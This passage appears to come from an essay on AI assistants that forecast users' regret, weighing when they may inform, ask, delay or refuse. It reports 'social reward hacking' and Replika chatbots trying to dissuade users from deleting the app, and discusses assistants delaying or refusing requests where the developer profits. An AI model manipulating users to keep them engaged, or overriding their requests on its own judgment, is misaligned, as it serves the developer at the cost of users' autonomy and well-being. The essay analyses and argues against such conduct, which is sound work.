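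Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to raise a short-term measure, such as conversation length, at the expense of a user's long-term well-being. Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it, by rewarding whatever raises the measure. They report that chatbots made by Replika, a company that sells AI companions, have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. A system that could forecast regret well would be more persuasive, because it could tell users they would regret leaving.

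Surveys can also mislead an honest company. Suppose it asks users every month how satisfied they are, and those who move to a new city and make friends there stop opening the app. The movers who still answer will be lonelier than movers in general, and the assistant will learn that moving makes people unhappy. Timing matters too, because a three-month survey will count someone who struggles for three months and then settles in as a warning against moving, even though a three-year survey would count the same move as a success.

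Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat their tests after major updates. Disclosure would help, but a user learns very little from the phrase "long-term well-being" unless she also knows who was asked, what they were asked and when. Auditors could also compare how often an assistant predicts regret for requests that cost the company money and for similar requests that don't. If it warns against 30% of cancellations of its own service but only 10% of cancellations of comparable services, the company should have to explain the difference.

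A simpler safeguard is to forbid an assistant from delaying or refusing a request because of a forecast when its developer would gain from the delay or refusal. The assistant could still give the forecast if it also disclosed the developer's interest. This rule would sometimes prevent a useful intervention, but users can't check forecasts of their own feelings well enough to tell the useful ones from those that serve the developer.

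### Matching the response to the case

The off-switch calculation so far assumes that a right refusal helps the woman exactly as much as a wrong one hurts her. Suppose instead that a right refusal gains her G and a wrong one costs her L. Deferring is then better when

(1 − p) × q × L > p × (1 − q) × G

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, this means L must be more than 2.25 times G. A wrong refusal does little harm if she can accept the job next week, but she may lose a career if the firm hires someone else tonight. Even an assistant that forecasts better than she does should therefore defer when she can't undo its intervention but could undo her own decision.

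High stakes alone don't favour refusal, because multiplying G and L by the same number leaves the inequality unchanged. But they do justify more effort to inform her, so a warning that takes a minute to read is worth sending if she is moving to another city but not if she is choosing a sandwich.

The assistant also has to consider how easily a user could reverse what she has asked for. If she orders a refundable train ticket, it should buy the ticket. If she dictates a furious resignation letter at two in the morning, her employer may hold her to it, while waiting until breakfast would do her very little harm. Her anger will probably pass, so she may well want something different by then. A short delay is reasonable as long as the assistant tells her about it and sends the letter at once if she insists.

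Prior consent matters most for the strongest responses. If the woman has told her assistant never to accept a job for her during a bad week, it can refuse on her authority instead of its own. The table applies these considerations to each response.

| Response | What would justify it | In the case of the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Relevant evidence and a decision important enough to interrupt | Give the forecasts of 6 and 7, their likely error and where they come from |
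| Ask | Real doubt about what she is trying to achieve | Ask whether she would still go if she expected to be slightly less satisfied |
| Delay | A request she can't easily undo, a state that may pass and little cost in waiting | Suggest waiting until morning if the offer stands for a week |
| Set a default | Her agreement to the arrangement and an easy way to change it | Draft a request to work from home, to send only if she has agreed to that plan |
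| Refuse | An earlier instruction from her that clearly covers the case | Hold back the acceptance because she asked it to do so in bad weeks |
| Act otherwise | An earlier instruction that also names the alternative action | Decline the offer because she told it to decline any that expire in a bad week |

The user's earlier instruction has to be specific. Accepting a company's terms of service is not enough, and neither is choosing a coach mode, which lets the assistant challenge her decisions but not override them. She must also be able to withdraw the instruction, or she has given her assistant permanent control over part of her life. But if she can cancel it instantly, it won't restrain her in the bad week she wrote it for.

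She can avoid both problems by choosing a notice period, such as 24 hours, when she gives the instruction. If she has a bad week and asks the assistant to accept the job, it reminds her of the rule and holds the letter for a day. If she still wants to go after that, it sends the letter, whatever it forecasts. She should also decide in advance what happens if an offer expires within the 24 hours, because otherwise she could lose the job while the assistant waits.
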